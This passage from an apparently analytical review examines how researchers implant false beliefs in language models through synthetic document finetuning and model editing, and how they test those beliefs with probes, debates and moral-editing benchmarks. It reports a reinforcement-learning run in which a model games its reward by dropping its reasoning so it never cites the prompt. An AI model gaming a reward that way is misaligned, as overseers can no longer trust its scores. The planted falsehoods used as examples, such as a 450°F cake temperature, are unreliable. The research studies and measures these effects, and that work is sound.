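The best evidence that direct questions are an incomplete test comes from a variation on SDF. The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, the training text consisted of paraphrases of the universe context. Using more prompts made little difference to the results on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the scores on the tests of generality. Two models could therefore be equally likely to answer "450°F" when asked for the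 temperature, even if only one would use it in a recipe.

### AlphaEdit and claims with many parts

AlphaEdit's failure is weaker evidence about single facts than it looks, because the researchers were using it to implant whole stories, which they had to break into single-sentence edits. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. A longer sentence identifies the amendment but distorts the edit, because the key is the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about everything earlier in the sentence. The researchers tried using many rewordings of each sentence, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

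The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story. It doesn't show whether using AlphaEdit to edit Darrieux's mother tongue would affect the plans for her interviews. A fairer comparison would give both methods one short claim, such as the oven temperature, which fits AlphaEdit's format. There is little reason to expect AlphaEdit to do well even then, because it did badly on the chained questions of Jung and colleagues, which start from single facts.

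### Instructions to doubt, critique and debate

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by asking open questions about each claim, then adding three kinds of pressure. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was false in a passage that asserted the claim, then answer the question again. In the third, a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the model that the claim was wrong.

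| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses most claims, but fewer egregious ones | Seldom uses them | Uses most claims, but fewer egregious ones |
| Causal questions and estimates | Uses the claims | Seldom uses them | Uses the claims |
| Instruction to doubt | Belief falls sharply | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a passage | Often rejects the claim | Fails | Keeps all but the least plausible claims |
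| Debate | Often gives the claim up | Fails | Keeps most claims, but is weaker on some egregious ones |

The prompted models show why use alone doesn't establish belief. One was given a prompt containing the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. The model repeated this when asked, but when instructed to doubt, it answered that the voters had rejected the amendment. When asked to critique its earlier answer, it added that 59% had voted against. The correct account was still in its weights, and the prompt had only overridden it. The SDF model kept giving the false result in both tests.

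However, the instruction to doubt is an easier test for SDF models. The model is told to disregard what it was taught, which for a prompted model clearly refers to a text in the conversation. An SDF model has no such text and no hint about which of its beliefs is false. The critique and the debate are fairer tests because they identify the claim for both models, and the SDF models did better than the prompted models on those too.

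The published debate with the SDF model about Kansas is also only modest support for a deep belief, because the opponent offered no contrary evidence. The opponent argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was hardly "decisive", a word the model hadn't used, and never stated that the amendment had failed. The model defended its position with details from its universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties.

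The SDF models gave up the implanted claim much more often when Slocum and colleagues supplied the evidence, through a simulated web search that returned the full true account. But for most grades of claim, a search that returned the false account moved the unedited model away from the truth about as far as the true account moved the SDF models toward it. Gu and colleagues had found that a smaller model also readily followed a supplied passage. If belief depth means behaving like ordinary knowledge, yielding to a detailed source doesn't count against an implanted claim, because ordinary knowledge yields too.

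Some beliefs appeared in one task but not in another. The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when critiquing a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models the true and false universe contexts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in the egregious claims. The cake claim is one of these, so a model's writing 450°F in a recipe is limited evidence that it would still choose 450°F after reading both accounts.

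### Believing and playing along

A model might also use and defend a claim because it is pretending to believe it. For comparison, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on the open questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers then devised situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model that is only pretending should give up the false answer there, and the unedited model often did. For the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the SDF models kept to the false answer much more often, which suggests that they weren't merely pretending.

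By contrast, the researchers trained models on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true, and the models no longer asserted the facts once the instruction was removed. Starting every training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false lowered belief only in the egregious claims. Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference.

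These results complicate the comparison with human belief. A person who read thousands of articles about 450°F cakes, each labelled as a deception, would have good reason not to believe them. The SDF models absorbed the more plausible claims anyway, although the original model could easily identify the labelled documents as false when asked. SDF can produce a state that the model uses and defends like a belief, but that state doesn't seem to come from weighing the evidence. Hase and colleagues had doubted that more next-word training would teach a model to weigh evidence.

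### More time to think

Models that write out their reasoning might notice that a false claim conflicts with the rest of what they know. The team tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six claims, including the cake temperature. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to be increasingly rigorous, or to imagine thinking for anywhere from five seconds to a working day. They also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced the model's belief in the claims when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. Beyond that, the model only repeated itself.

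One of Qwen's answers about cakes discussed both temperatures, described 350°F as common advice and concluded that 450°F was right. The old temperature was still in the model, but as a fact about what people recommend. That is compatible with a changed belief, because a person who changes their mind about baking still remembers what the recipe books say.

The models changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When they did, they tended to move towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training gives reasoning models no incentive to question their firm beliefs. If so, long reasoning was a weak challenge to the new beliefs, and future models better trained in self-criticism might reject the same claims.

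### What ordinary truth probes detect

Since a model could behave as though a claim were true without representing it as true, the researchers also examined its activations. They trained a truth probe, in this case a logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where h is the activation vector at the last token, taken from layer 35 of the 70-billion-weight model. Training chooses the vector w and the number b. The training set was 200 multiple-choice questions with an answer filled in, half of them presumably right and half wrong, about how to classify companies, artists, plants and other entries from an encyclopaedia. None concerned the implanted claims.

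To test the cake claim, researchers answer a question about oven temperature once with "450°F" and once with "350°F", then run the probe on both versions. The edit succeeds only if the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Prompted claims and SDF claims both did well by this standard, except for the most egregious ones. When the probe misclassifies answers this way, Slocum and colleagues take it, in their summary of the study, as a sign that the model genuinely believes the claim.

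That reading is doubtful because the prompted models' activations passed the test, yet those models dropped the same claims under challenge. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt, the probe's agreement with prompted claims fell more than its agreement with SDF claims. The probe may therefore detect which answer the model treats as correct in the current conversation, which a prompt can change temporarily without changing the weights.

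The result also depends on the format. When conversations stated the claim in ordinary sentences, the probe classified the implanted claims as true less often. It also frequently classified false statements as true in the unedited model, so its results in this format are weak evidence of what the edit changed.

### Probes trained to catch the implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether any direction in activation space separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They call this adversarial probing, because the probe is trained on examples of implanted falsehoods, which it has to detect. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. They included implanted true claims to keep the probe from relying on a shortcut, such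 as labelling everything from a synthetic document as false.

These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only SDF claims about recent events: all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When the team left the implanted true claims out of the training set, so that the probes could also use signs of synthetic text, the probes identified more of the claims from before the cutoff but still none from after it.

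The three exceptions from before the cutoff are the most informative because the training data contradicted them, while events after the cutoff required little change of belief. The experiment shows that a direction learned from 59 topics didn't carry over to the sixtieth. It can't establish that the undetected claims are linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, as Slocum and colleagues describe them, because that would mean no direction separates the two. Another direction, perhaps specific to one claim, might still do so.

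Detecting an implanted belief doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Someone can believe a fact and also remember reading it in a sensational magazine, and that memory would distinguish the fact from their other beliefs without making them doubt it. The synthetic documents were somewhat sensational, using far more words for surprise than ordinary web text. SDF models often stated the implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

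To see what a probe was using, the team broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that splits activations into many features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. One feature that counted towards "true" responded to normal or typical things. Among those that counted towards "false", one responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and others to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. The normality feature fits the explanation that the probe had detected the documents' tone. The false-statement features fit disbelief better, but any truth probe would probably contain them because it has to recognise ordinary falsehoods.

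Detection may also have been easier because the researchers left ordinary web pages out of the training mixture for this experiment to save computing time. Including such pages may reduce the traces that finetuning leaves in activations.

A researcher could test Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use by pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model writes code for an oven. If the temperature in the code went back to 350°F, the direction would affect how the model uses the claim. If only the tone changed, the direction would probably be only a trace left by the documents.

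### Making a model believe whatever the prompt states

Putting a claim in the prompt takes little compute but has only a shallow effect on the model, while SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the two methods in prompt-conditioned SDF, which uses the model they had trained to accept any fact in a tag in the prompt. They tested whether the model treated a new false fact in the tag as its own knowledge.

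Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the tag or the prompt, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase, reaching 0.86 at 10,000 facts. The test facts weren't among the training facts, but the same generator had written both. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose in the same way from a lower starting point.

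The headline rates seem to include some responses that cite the prompt, contrary to the definition, because an appendix gives lower rates for responses that never cite it: about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The difference was much greater for Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, which acted on the fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

It is debatable whether citing the prompt should count against belief. Someone who says "according to her biographer, Darrieux grew up speaking English" may well believe it. Sutradhar and Roger exclude such answers because they want the model to treat the fact as something it already knew, which requires more than accepting the fact.

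The automatic judge also passed some doubtful cases. In one of the passing transcripts that the paper prints from a random draw, the tagged fact is that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the user asks for a calculation "based on this account". The model reasons that Python was created in 2015 "as per the given account", which is closer to following a premise than to believing it.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model used a tagged fact nearly as often as a model trained on that one fact with ordinary SDF, except for events after the cutoff, where it tended to attribute the fact to the prompt. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than SDF models did.

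The trained model was weaker when challenged. Some questions assumed the true fact, so a model had to contradict the user to keep to the false one, and SDF models did better on these in every grade. In another test, the user objected twice, first citing reliable sources and then claiming to have checked authoritative references. On a set of 80 false facts, the unedited model still asserted the tagged fact after both objections in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. The trained model did much better than a plain prompt, but SDF models kept asserting the false fact even more often.

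### Looking for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger wanted evidence that didn't depend on what the model chose to say. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates a middle layer's activations into words. For an activation h in layer ℓ, the lens estimates how a small change there would alter the final layer, and uses that estimate as a linear map J:

$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

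Here "norm" and W_U are the model's own last steps, which rescale the final vector and turn it into a score for every token. The researchers counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They expected a model to produce such words internally when it repeats something it takes to be untrue.

The table shows the average count in layers 16 to 28, measured where the tag closes, so before the model has written anything:

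| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | False | 0.534 |
| Unedited | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts that other SDF models learned | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The unedited model clearly distinguishes false facts from true ones here. The SDF models lose this distinction for the one fact they learned, and the prompt-conditioned model shows no sign of it for any fact in the tag. Taken at face value, this means the prompt-conditioned model doesn't internally treat what it asserts as false.

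But part of the drop is not specific to the tagged fact, because training also lowered the count for false statements in general. For plainly false statements in the prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the unedited model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. A faulty translation doesn't seem to be the reason, because fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results.

The count also depends on the word list, which covers error, falsehood and deception but apparently not pretending or supposing. A model that treated the tagged fact as a pretend premise might represent "assume" or "pretend" internally and still get a count near zero. Running the lens on an unedited model told to pretend would show whether the method can distinguish pretence from belief.

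Some evidence suggests that the count tracks belief. Across models, those with lower counts tended to hold out against objections. Within a single model, the count was related to holding out only after a further stage of training, when the model more often gave up facts with higher counts (rank correlation −0.37). Before that stage, the correlation was 0.03.

### When training targets the measure

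The further stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sutradhar and Roger gave a reward of 1 when a response acted on the tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This reward is nearly identical to the definition of the belief rate. They warn that a higher belief rate after this training is hard to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more.

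Their failed attempts show how easily this can happen. In one run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and its belief rate reached 1.0, because a response with hardly any reasoning has few places to cite the prompt. In another run, which also rewarded indirect references to the prompt, the belief rate rose to 0.95, but on direct questions, 78 to 93% of the responses counted as believing cited the prompt. Even with an early safeguard against empty reasoning, 17% of the rewarded responses were not genuine cases of belief.

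The final version improved less clearly on measures that were not part of the reward. The model withstood two objections in 55% of conversations, up from 47%, but it did slightly worse than before on questions that took the true fact for granted. The lens found almost no falsity words even before reinforcement learning, so that training can't have caused the low count. The lens would no longer be independent of the reward if a developer began to reward low counts.

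Choosing a method by its score on a measure can also weaken the measure, though less than training on it directly. Slocum and colleagues developed their SDF recipe by trying variations of it on Llama 70B, which later scored highest for belief of all the models they tested. Gemma models, and Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned off, scored about 20% lower on two of the tests. Llama may be easier to persuade, or the recipe may suit Llama and the tests used to refine it. Slocum and colleagues can't tell which, but new tests that weren't used to develop the recipe would help to decide.

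## Applying the factual tests to moral judgements and values

Every edit so far has concerned a claim that is true or false, such as Darrieux's mother tongue or the right temperature for a cake. A developer might instead want a model to value honesty more or judge a broken promise less harshly. Two benchmarks adapt the factual tests to moral edits like these. CounterMoral rewrites short moral statements in the style of CounterFact, and BehaviorBench edits a model's choices and verdicts in described situations.

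### CounterMoral

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) replaces the triple of subject, relation and object with an action, a verb and a judgement. In one template, the action is "confessing to a mistake", the verb "demonstrates" and the judgement "accountability", which the edit changes to "self-incrimination".

GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 of these templates, based on four ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism by their effects on everyone's well-being, virtue ethics by the character they show, and care ethics by how well they serve relationships and people's needs. For each theory, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as "telling the truth", and about ten specific versions of each, such as "being transparent in business dealings". Each template has ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb, and ten neighbouring prompts for which the old judgement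 should still be right.

Ripa and Davies ran their experiments in 2024, mainly on GPT-2 XL. They compared ROME with LoRA and three other methods. FT-L finetunes a single layer. SERAC stores edits in a memory and sends the questions they cover to a second model. IKE puts the edit in the prompt with worked demonstrations. These are the averages for 300 specific actions per theory:

| Measure | FT-L | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
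|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Action reworded | 16% | 86% | 27% | 75% | 81% |
| Verb reworded | 18% | 93% | 79% | 73% | 57% |
| Probability change on neighbouring prompts (percentage points) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The efficacy scores probably include partial credit for matching tokens. FT-L averages 63% with a standard deviation of 39 points, but the standard deviation would be 48 if each edit either passed or failed on its one prompt. Targets such as "self-incrimination" are several tokens long, so teacher forcing could have raised the scores here as it did on zsRE.

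ROME's low score on reworded actions follows from its design. Ripa and Davies computed its key at the last token of the action phrase, so "owning up to an error" produces a different key from "confessing to a mistake". On rewordings of the broad actions, ROME scored 47% with Llama-2-7b and 30% with GPT-2 XL. MEMIT, given 300 edits at once, had an efficacy of 93% but scored 26% on reworded actions.

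Ripa and Davies conclude that editing can change a model's moral outlook. Because LoRA did best, they also suggest that a model's moral reasoning may be spread more widely across its weights than its factual knowledge is. But they made no factual edits for comparison, and LoRA might have done best on those too.

### BehaviorBench

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "behaviour editing" and a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. The edits target the model's answer about what it would do in 201 scenarios, and its verdict on an action somebody else has taken in the other 800. They go both towards and away from the choice or verdict that the dataset labels as good.

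In one of the clear-cut scenarios, a student discusses a group project. The good option is to give teammates credit for their work, and the bad one is to play down their efforts. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 turn the scenarios into open questions, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" The model then can't just pick a letter, but its answer still describes conduct in a hypothetical situation and doesn't show whether it would share credit in an actual report.

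The team tested nine models with open weights and 20 commercial ones. Their main methods were ROME, FT-M and stating the edit in the prompt. Only prompting could be used on the commercial models, because it doesn't require access to the weights. ROME and FT-M were highly effective for both benevolent and harmful edits. Prompting was less consistent, and with commercial models it worked much better for benevolent edits than for harmful ones. The newer commercial models of the time, especially those trained to reason, were harder to steer towards harm.

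Besides efficacy, Huang and colleagues measured moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. These scenarios include ones that the edit didn't target. They found that a single edit could change moral accuracy across many scenarios. Judgements about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, and those about duties were the least.

General abilities seemed unaffected. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 1.2 points of the unedited model's. The result for one of these tests, the school maths problems in GSM8K, is doubtful because the unedited model's reported accuracy was 99.6%. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.0% for the later Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of the same problems. The other three tests showed no sign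 of serious damage.

### A new description or a new approval

The new answer in the Darrieux edit conflicts with the old one, at least for someone with a single mother tongue, but CounterMoral's targets often don't conflict with the original judgements. A person who confesses to a mistake takes responsibility for it and gives evidence against themselves, so "accountability" and "self-incrimination" can both be accurate. An edit could therefore switch a model's answer from one word to the other without changing its judgement that people ought to confess.

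This is especially clear in the utilitarian templates. One edit changes what "funding wildlife conservation" protects from biodiversity to tourism, and a utilitarian would count both as benefits. Other templates come closer to a change of attitude. In one, someone pays for an item that a stranger left behind, and the edit changes "generosity" to "interference", which is hard to read as praise. But the benchmark still scores only the word, and it has no follow-up question about whether the person acted well.

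Some templates are factual claims about public opinion. For example, one edit changes the completion of "Stealing from a store is seen as" from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". This could change the model's belief about how society sees shoplifting without changing its judgement that shoplifting is wrong.

The edits may also have had little to replace. To check whether the unedited GPT-2 XL favoured the original judgement, Ripa and Davies subtracted the probability of the new judgement from that of the original. The difference was clearest for utilitarianism, small for deontology, and close to zero for care and virtue ethics. They interpret the near-zero difference to mean that the model gave the two judgements about equal probability. The difference may also have been close to zero because both probabilities were tiny, since a sentence about confessing can continue in thousands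 of ways. In either case, the model had no strong tendency to give the original judgement.

BehaviorBench's verdicts avoid the problem of compatible descriptions, because an action can't be both right and wrong in the same respect. In one of its ambiguous scenarios, however, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's life, and the dataset labels refusal as the good action, though thoughtful people disagree about such cases. An edited model that stopped matching this label would score lower on moral accuracy even if its judgement had changed without becoming worse.

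Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition is therefore hard to apply to values. Some moral claims, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, are almost as uncontroversial as simple facts, but a probe that works on these may be detecting what most people accept. The conditions of coherence and use still apply. If the model's attitude towards confession has really changed, it should give compatible answers to "Was she right to confess?" and "Should she have kept quiet?", and its advice to someone in her position should change too.

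### Rewordings and new situations

Ripa and Davies call their paraphrase scores "portability", a term other researchers use for propagation. LoRA's score of 86% means that the new judgement usually carried over to other ways of naming the same action. Paraphrasing is a reasonable test of generalisation for a fact, because every paraphrase of the question has the same answer, but a value has to apply to situations not mentioned in the edit. Someone who comes to care more about honesty will act differently when selling a car, writing a reference or returning excess change, and descriptions of these situations may share no words with "confessing to a mistake".

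CounterMoral's two levels of action, broad and specific, could support a better test. Ripa and Davies edited the two levels separately. A researcher could instead edit only "telling the truth" and then ask about "being transparent in business dealings". An edit that only linked a phrase to a word would probably fail this test, since the two phrases have so little in common.

It is hard to choose the expected answers for moral judgements. Suppose a model has been edited to treat confession as self-incrimination. That description fits confessing to the police, but it fits poorly when a child tells a parent about a broken vase. A person who accepted the edited statement might apply it to one case and not the other, and the template gives no basis for deciding which cases it should cover. Testers could avoid a fixed answer key by asking the model for a general rule and checking whether its verdicts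 follow that rule, though the model might apply a sensible rule badly.

### Which judgements should stay the same

For the template about stealing from a store, CounterMoral's neighbouring prompts include tax evasion, insider trading and illegal downloading. To get a perfect locality score, the model must judge these the same way after the edit as before. But if the model had really come to regard shoplifting as social rebellion, it might reasonably take a similar view of illegal downloading. The prompts are supposed to be unrelated to the edit, yet GPT-4 selected them because the same judgement applies to all of them. The test therefore penalises a model for treating similar cases alike, which moral reasoning commonly requires.

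The near-perfect locality scores are weak evidence for another reason. Ripa and Davies first checked whether the edited and unedited models gave the same response, but every method got an identical score. They then switched to the absolute change in the judgement's probability:

$$\left|\,p(y \mid q) - p_0(y \mid q)\,\right|$$

where q is a neighbouring prompt, y is the judgement, and p₀ and p are probabilities before and after the edit. If the model initially gave "accountability" a probability of 0.1%, an edit that made the word three times as likely would change the score by only 0.2 percentage points. An edit that removed the word altogether would change it by 0.1 points.

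The results fit this explanation. The changes were largest for utilitarianism, where the unedited model had the clearest preference for the old judgements, and almost zero for care ethics, where it had hardly any. Low scores may therefore reflect how rarely GPT-2 XL used these words before editing. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their locality method and prompts are limited. A ratio of probabilities, or the KL divergence, would be more sensitive.

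BehaviorBench has a conflict between its definition and its findings. Huang and colleagues define the goal of an edit partly by the condition

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside the edited set}$$

where f and f* are the model before and after the edit. In words, behaviour in all other situations must stay the same. They then present a shift in global moral alignment after a single edit as something that behaviour editing can achieve. By their own formula, this shift is a failure of locality.

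A developer could keep the formula by making the edited set much larger. A developer who wants a generally kinder model could include every situation that calls for kindness, and changes in those situations would then be successes. But the developer would have to define the set before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could count an unchanged answer as good locality and a changed one as a useful shift, and no result could be evidence against the method.

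A global shift in moral accuracy also needn't be a shift in values. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of good and bad actions, so a model that gave the same verdict on everything would score about 50%. If a harmful edit lowered accuracy from 90% to 50%, the model might only have started answering "acceptable" every time. A model with reversed values would call good actions wrong and bad ones acceptable, and its score would fall towards zero. Reporting accuracy separately for good and bad actions would distinguish a bias towards one answer from a reversal of values, as signal detection theory does for true-or-false answers.

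*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training models on one value at a time and measuring how well they then follow each of many others, without first dividing the values into related and unrelated ones. The results form a table G, where G(v₁, v₂) is the effect on value v₂ of training on value v₁. For an edit that promotes honesty, such a table could show effects on both fairness and politeness. Researchers would still have to decide which effects they wanted, but they would have measured both before counting either as damage.

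### Weighing one value against another

The chained questions in MQuAKE work because two facts can determine a third, whatever else is true. Values rarely combine this way. Suppose an edit makes a model care more about honesty, and a user asks whether to tell a dying friend that his novel is bad, which would be honest but unkind. The right answer for this model depends on how much weight it gave honesty and kindness before the edit, how much the edit raised the weight of honesty, and how much the truth would hurt the friend.

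If the model still recommends silence, the edit may have failed, or it may have worked without making honesty outweigh kindness. Factual edits have a milder form of this problem. The Darrieux edit, for example, doesn't determine where she was born. Researchers testing a factual edit can set such questions aside and test only the consequences that strictly follow from it. But when a value competes with others, editing it leaves almost every practical question open.

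Absolute rules are an exception. "Lying is always wrong" entails that lying to the dying friend is wrong, so if an edit made a model believe the rule, a chained question could test for that consequence. CounterMoral's templates don't state such rules, even for deontology, the most likely of its four theories to include them. For example, "Cheating on an exam illustrates creativity" doesn't state whether cheating is permitted.

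Researchers can also check whether a model's verdicts are consistent without knowing which are right. If a model prefers honesty to kindness and kindness to punctuality in a given case, it should also prefer honesty to punctuality in that case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines whether models' economic choices meet conditions like this. If a model's preferences are circular, a trader can in theory take a little money from it each time it goes round the circle. Such a model would have no stable weighting of values for an edit to change.

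### Theories and ideologies

Broader beliefs are harder still to edit and test, because no single sentence states them. A Marxist and a free-market liberal disagree about wages, property, history and the purpose of the state, and about what counts as good evidence on these subjects. Either could change their view on any one of these subjects and keep the rest of the ideology. Similarly, when a scientific theory's prediction fails, its supporters can usually keep the theory by adjusting a minor assumption.

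Making many separate edits doesn't give a model a new moral theory. Ripa and Davies used MEMIT to apply all 300 specific utilitarian edits to one model. Even if every edit had worked, the model would have acquired 300 new descriptions of consequences, but it might be no more or less inclined to judge actions by their consequences, which is what makes someone a utilitarian.

Cao and colleagues studied beliefs that come with supporting reasons, although these are still facts of a sort. They edited models to report that each of 261 American public figures held the opposite political position on one issue. They scored answers 0 for failing to state the new position, 1 for stating it without consistent evidence, and 2 for stating it with consistent evidence. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.99, so it mostly stated the new position without supporting it. On multiple-choice questions,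 it chose the new position 94.5% of the time, but only 33.0% of its answers passed when it had to analyse the evidence first.

When the question asked for evidence, the score rose to 1.91, because the model invented statements and news reports to fit the new position. So when an edited model gives reasons for its view, it may have made them up to support an answer it was going to give anyway. Someone testing for a changed ideology would need to check whether those reasons also affect the model's other answers.

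The edits also changed the model's answers about the same person's views on other issues. The model scored 1.73 out of 2 on these questions before editing and 0.08 after ROME, which means that it stopped giving the recorded position almost every time. One surprising fact could justify some change, because a person's political positions tend to be related and a politician who turned out to oppose a party on one issue might oppose it on others, but it can't justify a change this large. ROME's key represents the person, so its edit probably affected anything the model said about them. FT-M also changed the model's answers about other people's positions on the same issue, which a relation between one person's views can't justify.

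*Value Drifts* (2025) measures broader attitudes as patterns of stances across topics such as climate change. It reports that the first stage of chat training, on example conversations, largely determined the models' stances, and that later training on human preferences changed them little. Different sets of example conversations led to different stances, even though such conversations are usually meant to teach models to follow instructions. A pattern of stances measures an ideology better than any single sentence does, but a model could reproduce the pattern without the reasoning that connects the stances.

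Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) seems more promising for broad beliefs because its documents can describe many connected claims. But Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth on isolated facts, and they note that they didn't test larger belief systems or normative beliefs (beliefs about what ought to be).

Documents for a moral claim are also harder to write. The universe context for a false law of gravity describes different orbits, but it is unclear what would be different in a world where lying was less wrong. Most philosophers accept that two actions can't differ only in whether they are right, so if one lie is wrong and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as who gets hurt. The documents could describe a world in which lies do less harm, but this would change the model's factual beliefs and could leave its values as they were. They could also describe a society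 that tolerates lying, which would teach the model about other people's values. Or they could present arguments that lying is less serious than people think. Any of these might change the model's answers to moral questions, but only the arguments are aimed directly at its values, and even then the model might learn only that such arguments exist.

### Narrow edits as changes in behaviour

A defender of moral editing can reply that developers seldom need to change a model's values. Suppose a company's assistant sometimes leaves junior staff's contributions out of project summaries, and the company wants it to name everyone who worked on a project. The company doesn't need the model to care about fairness, just as an employer can require staff to follow a code of conduct that some of them think is mistaken.

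This reply is sound as long as the claim is equally narrow. BehaviorBench's efficacy score measures whether a model gives the intended answer in a described situation, and Huang and colleagues obtained high scores without obvious damage to general abilities. Ripa and Davies point out that a developer can add or remove LoRA's extra weights as needed, so one base model could serve groups with different moral expectations. For both uses, it is enough that the model reliably gives the intended responses and its other responses stay the same.

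The tests should then match the job. For the project summaries, the company could write 200 new requests that mention several contributors, let the model answer freely, and count how many summaries name them all. Another 200 requests could mention people who had nothing to do with the work, to catch a model that passes the first test by crediting everyone mentioned. If the edited model got 190 right in each set, up from 120 in the first and down from 195 in the second, the company would have good evidence that the edit worked, without having to decide what the model believes about fairness.

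### Measuring a trade-off before and after the edit

If a developer does claim that a value has changed, a more direct test is to measure how much of one good the model would give up for another, which economists call an exchange rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates exchange rates for language models by fitting a curve for how much a model values different quantities of a good, then calculating how many units of one good are worth a given amount of another. The same method could show how an edit affected the weight a model gives to honesty. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

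Maya, an accountant, made a mistake in a client's tax return. The researcher stipulates that it did no harm, that nobody will ever find it, and that confessing would have no legal consequences and wouldn't damage her reputation. But if she tells the client, she must spend C pounds of her own money redoing the return. The model chooses whether she should tell the client or keep quiet. The stipulations keep a change in the model's factual beliefs, such as how often clients sue, from being mistaken for a change in its values. The researcher should also check that the model accepts the stipulated facts by asking it a few questions about them.

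The cost is then varied from £100 to £10,000. A simple formula for the probability that the model recommends confessing is

$$P(\text{confess} \mid C) = \frac{1}{1 + (C/C_{50})^{k}}$$

C₅₀ is the cost at which the model is equally likely to choose either option, so it measures how much the model values honesty here. The number k measures how sharply the choice depends on cost, and a smaller k means noisier choices. The choice probabilities can come from repeated answers or directly from the model's probabilities for the two options. Each question should appear with the options in both orders.

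Suppose that the unedited model has C₅₀ = £1,000 and k = 1. Three different edits, all meant to make the model value honesty more, could have these effects:

| Cost of confessing | Unedited model | Honesty gets more weight (C₅₀ = £4,000, k = 1) | Choices get noisier (C₅₀ = £1,000, k = 0.5) | Model learns a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 91% | 98% | 76% | 95% |
| £300 | 77% | 93% | 65% | 95% |
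| £1,000 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| £3,000 | 25% | 57% | 37% | 95% |
| £10,000 | 9% | 29% | 24% | 95% |

A benchmark that included only the £10,000 case would show more honesty after all three edits. Testing the full range of costs distinguishes them. An edit that gives honesty more weight makes the model recommend confession more often at every cost and moves the indifference point from £1,000 to £4,000. If an edit only makes the choices noisier, the model recommends confession more often at high costs but less often at low ones, and the indifference point stays at £1,000.

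The fixed answer is harder to interpret, because someone who believed in an absolute duty to confess would also give the same answer regardless of the consequences. The researcher could add cases where this duty doesn't apply, such as one in which a colleague made the mistake and has already told the client. If the model still recommends that Maya confess, it has probably learnt to give that answer whenever a prompt mentions a mistake.

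In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) similarly separate what a model prefers from how consistently it acts on its preferences. They estimate both from choices in games where an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. They also account for occasional random choices, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a failure to plan ahead. Otherwise, researchers could mistake poor planning for selfishness.

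#### Comparing the change with ordinary variation

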